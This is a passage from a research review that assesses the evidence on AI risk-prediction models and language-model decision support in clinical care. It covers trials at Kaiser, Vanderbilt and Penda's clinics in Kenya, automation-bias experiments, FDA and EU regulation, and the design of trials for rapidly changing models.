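The result is good evidence for the combination of model, remote nurses and rapid-response teams, but it doesn't show how much the model contributed. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, US government agencies and Kaiser organizations funded the work.

Other designs are much weaker. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) covers 2,906 ward patients who triggered an alert. It compares the 1,409 whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours, called the "guided" group, with the rest. In the guided group, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the rest. But a patient whose heart stopped before anyone could respond may have been counted in the comparison group, which would make responding look protective even if it had no effect.

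### An accurate model that didn't prevent blood clots

*Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial at Vanderbilt's children's hospital. The trial tested the researchers' model, which estimates a young patient's risk of developing a blood clot in hospital. The record system randomly assigned each admission to the model-guided group or to usual care. In the model-guided group, a blood specialist reviewed patients whose estimated risk was at least 2.5% and, where suitable, recommended a drug that prevents clots.

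The model was accurate in the usual-care group, with an AUROC of 0.80, a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 90%. Walker and colleagues measured accuracy only in this group, where the model couldn't affect treatment. But clots were more common in admissions guided by the model (77 of 8,717) than in usual-care admissions (58 of 8,710), although the difference was not statistically significant.

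Most of the predictions never led to treatment.

| Step in the guided group | Admissions |
| --- | --- |
| Model found a high risk | 974 |
| Specialist team reviewed the record (weekdays only) | 490 |
| Team recommended the drug | 287 |
| Doctors started the drug | 74 |

In the usual-care group, 5.4% of high-risk patients developed a clot. At that rate, about four of the 74 treated patients would have developed one without the drug, so even a perfect drug could have prevented only those four. The trial was only large enough to detect a reduction of about 35 clots. It found no benefit from using the model this way, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if doctors followed the advice.

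It also does not show that the doctors were wrong. They often declined because the patient was about to go home or would soon have the central line removed, a tube in a large vein that can cause clots. A score based on the patient's record may not reflect such plans.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda's AI Consult is the best-studied language model tool in live care discussed here. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete an internship and then treat patients independently. The tool sends the officer's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment.

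In the first version, officers had to press a button to get comments. Penda's own staff checked 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later review, by a panel of physicians, of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The panel judged 99% of the responses consistent with local guidelines but found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), including 37 (2.5%) with major safety concerns. If Penda's staff had applied the panel's standard for harm, they would almost certainly have found at least one harmful response in 100 cases. If they had counted only major safety concerns, they would have had about an 8% chance of finding none. Penda's staff were therefore probably more lenient than the panel, or counted only serious dangers.

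Officers fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases. In 118 other visits, the tool helped them remove a risk from their original notes. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

The second version runs automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Korom and colleagues, who worked at Penda, OpenAI and the Nairobi county government, compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in that group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the drop in errors may also reflect better notes more than better care, since the tool prompts clinicians to write down missing details.

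In a later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a missed diagnosis or other safety event.

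| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospitalization or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Some adjustment was necessary because clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups; one supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. But before adjustment, treatment failure was more common with the tool, and an estimate that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence of a benefit. The trial makes a large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one.

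Quality ratings did improve, with the odds of a better rating about 1.7 times as high for both diagnosis and treatment plan. Reviewers judged 4.2% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of the sampled cases and partly in another 57%, so they seem to have left much good advice unused. The tool cost about four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents it appeared to save on antibiotics.

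The reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospitalizations and deaths to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe but acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

An average like this can hide real successes. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Such a case might not affect the main outcome, because a child with an undetected defect can seem well for 14 days.

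### Has anyone tested zero-shot risk prediction on live patients?

None of the trials described here tested a zero-shot model's predictions of later outcomes. AI Consult is a prompted general model, but its prompt includes solved examples and a summary of guidelines, and it comments on a visit instead of estimating the probability of a later outcome. Other randomized trials also tested advice or communication. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared usual care with care assisted by AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) tested a chatbot for patients about to see a specialist.

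The study closest to zero-shot prediction is observational. *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions* (Turan, Baydemir and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini to predict whether patients in a Turkish ICU would be discharged, and compared the predictions with the doctors' decisions. Agreement would show that a model can reproduce those doctors' decisions, but not whether the patients were ready to leave or whether the model could improve on the doctors' choices.

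The Kenyan trial does support the narrower claim that a clinic can run a prompted language model inside its record system during ordinary visits without obvious harm. It provides no evidence that when a prompted model predicts a 20% risk of readmission, about 20% of such patients are readmitted, or that anyone would benefit from seeing the prediction.

### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Experiments suggest that many of a model's mistakes can get through even when a clinician checks every output. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

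| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. But the figures don't show whether they would have done better with no suggestions, which depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose very experienced radiologists are right 75% of the time on their own. If a share e of the suggestions is wrong, their accuracy with the system is:

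0.823 × (1 − e) + 0.455 × e

This equals 75% when e is about 0.20. The system helps on average if its error rate is below that and does harm if it is above. In the experiment, 30% of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. That rate is useful for studying overreliance but may be far above the error rate of a real product.

Training may not prevent physicians from following wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan with physicians who had taken a course on AI. According to Patel, in the newsletter *AI-Rx*, each physician worked through six cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. One group got correct suggestions, and the other got suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in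 the second. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases was about 23 percentage points lower. Because both groups had AI suggestions, the trial measured the effect of wrong advice compared with correct advice, although Patel presents the loss as an effect of exposure to AI.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in a simulation with 223 health professionals, wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly below baseline, while correct advice greatly raised their chance of a correct decision. The paper adds that explanations don't reliably reduce overreliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

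Evidence from real visits is mixed on how readily clinicians follow AI output. Kenyan officers adopted more than half of the harmful advice that reviewers found in the first version of AI Consult. In the trial of the pre-visit chatbot, a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's reports from those of doctors who hadn't. The researchers treat this as strong evidence that doctors didn't simply adopt its output. The result is reassuring on that point, but it doesn't show what doctors would do with an incorrect report.

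These experiments tested diagnoses and ratings, not risk scores. A falsely low score could be harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis, because a doctor can't check a 3% probability against a single X-ray. Kaiser's program reduces this danger by hiding the scores from ward staff and having a nurse review each alert, but nobody reviews the patients the model misses.

### Legal duties and reporting guidelines

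In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) set out the conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions. The professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

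The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation of these conditions in January 2026, in *Clinical Decision Support Software*. It now intends not to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate", but it doesn't define that term. In one of the FDA's examples, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, software that estimates future cardiovascular risk from established clinical data can escape device regulation, but software that predicts imminent events can't. Software that warns of death or ICU transfer within hours would therefore probably count as a device. The status of a 30-day readmission score is less clear.

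The condition about independent review is hard for language models to meet. A probability read directly from the model gives a doctor no stated basis to review, and a written explanation may be as unreliable as GLoC-EHR's.

FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking and creates no legally enforceable duties, as Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes. Those duties come from the statute and regulations. According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, the FDA withdrew an older document on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after it issued the new guidance.

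The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment often falls into this group. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, including medical devices. Until then, manufacturers must comply with the EU's existing medical device rules.

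Reporting guidelines help readers judge a study, and journals may require them, but following them doesn't authorize a hospital to use a model.

- TRIPOD-LLM lists what researchers should report when they develop or test a language model for health care, such as the model version and the prompts.
- PROBAST+AI is a set of questions for judging whether a study of a prediction model is biased and whether it applies to the reader's patients.
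- DECIDE-AI covers early, small-scale use in live care, including how people interacted with the system.
- CONSORT-AI covers reports of randomized trials. Agweyu and colleagues followed it in reporting the Kenyan trial.

Following a reporting guideline does not show that a tool benefits patients. A benchmark paper could satisfy every item in TRIPOD-LLM without providing any evidence of benefit, and a trial that fully follows CONSORT-AI could find that the tool had no effect.

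### Are trials too slow?

Developers replace language models every few months, so by the time a trial is published, nobody may still choose the model it tested. GPT-4o was already old when the Kenyan results appeared in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues call their findings a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer models to do better. Waiting for a trial could also deprive patients of a useful tool, especially where doctors are scarce.

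Size is part of the problem. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which is a very large effect for a tool that only comments on notes. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂, the approximate number of patients needed in each group is:

n = 1.5 × 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detection. The 1.5 is the trial's allowance for similar outcomes among patients of the same clinician.

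| Effect to detect | Patients in both groups together |
| --- | --- |
| Treatment failure falls from 2.0% to 1.0% | 6,900 |
| Treatment failure falls from 2.0% to 1.6% | 52,000 |
| Deaths after an alert fall from 20.4% to 17.1% | 6,600 |

At the Kenyan trial's pace, enrolling 52,000 patients would take about 15 months. The researchers estimate that detecting modest effects on rarer events, such as hospitalization and death, would require more than 100,000 patients. Epocrates, a medical reference service, suggests that future trials may need composite outcomes or measures of the care process. Those produce results sooner, but the Kenyan trial shows that better process ratings don't guarantee a detectable benefit to patients.

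The objection is weaker for predictions about very sick inpatients, because bad outcomes are common among them. The last row of the table uses Kaiser's mortality without the program and the 16% reduction in risk. About 1,000 hospitalizations a month reached the alert threshold across Kaiser's 19 hospitals, so the hospitals could have enrolled enough patients in six or seven months. Randomization can also take little work, as at Vanderbilt, where the record system did it automatically.

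The steps after enrolment can take longer than enrolment itself. The Kenyan trial enrolled its patients in 12 weeks, but its results were published 11 months after enrolment ended. Analysing the data faster and releasing results early would have saved more time than enrolling fewer patients.

Another response is to test the workflow instead of one model. Korom and colleagues argue that the main bottleneck is now how clinics use models, not model quality, and they built AI Consult so that Penda could swap in another model. If they are right, a trial of the workflow should stay relevant after a model upgrade. But the clinic would still have to test each new version on saved cases, and run a new trial if the alerts or the staff's response changed substantially.

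An adaptive trial can handle model upgrades more formally. Researchers keep a comparison group throughout, add each new version as another group, and drop versions according to rules set in advance. They should compare each version only with patients treated over the same period, since care may improve for other reasons. But frequent upgrades divide the patients among many versions, so the trial may detect large harms but not small differences between models.

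Hospitals need to monitor models continuously, because no trial can cover every later change. But monitoring alone can't show that a model helps, and successful treatment can make accurate predictions look wrong. A hospital could solve both problems by withholding alerts for a small random share of patients and comparing their outcomes with everyone else's. This is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether the alerts help. Once good evidence shows that they save lives, the hospital could instead randomly assign patients to the old or new version of the model whenever it considers an upgrade.
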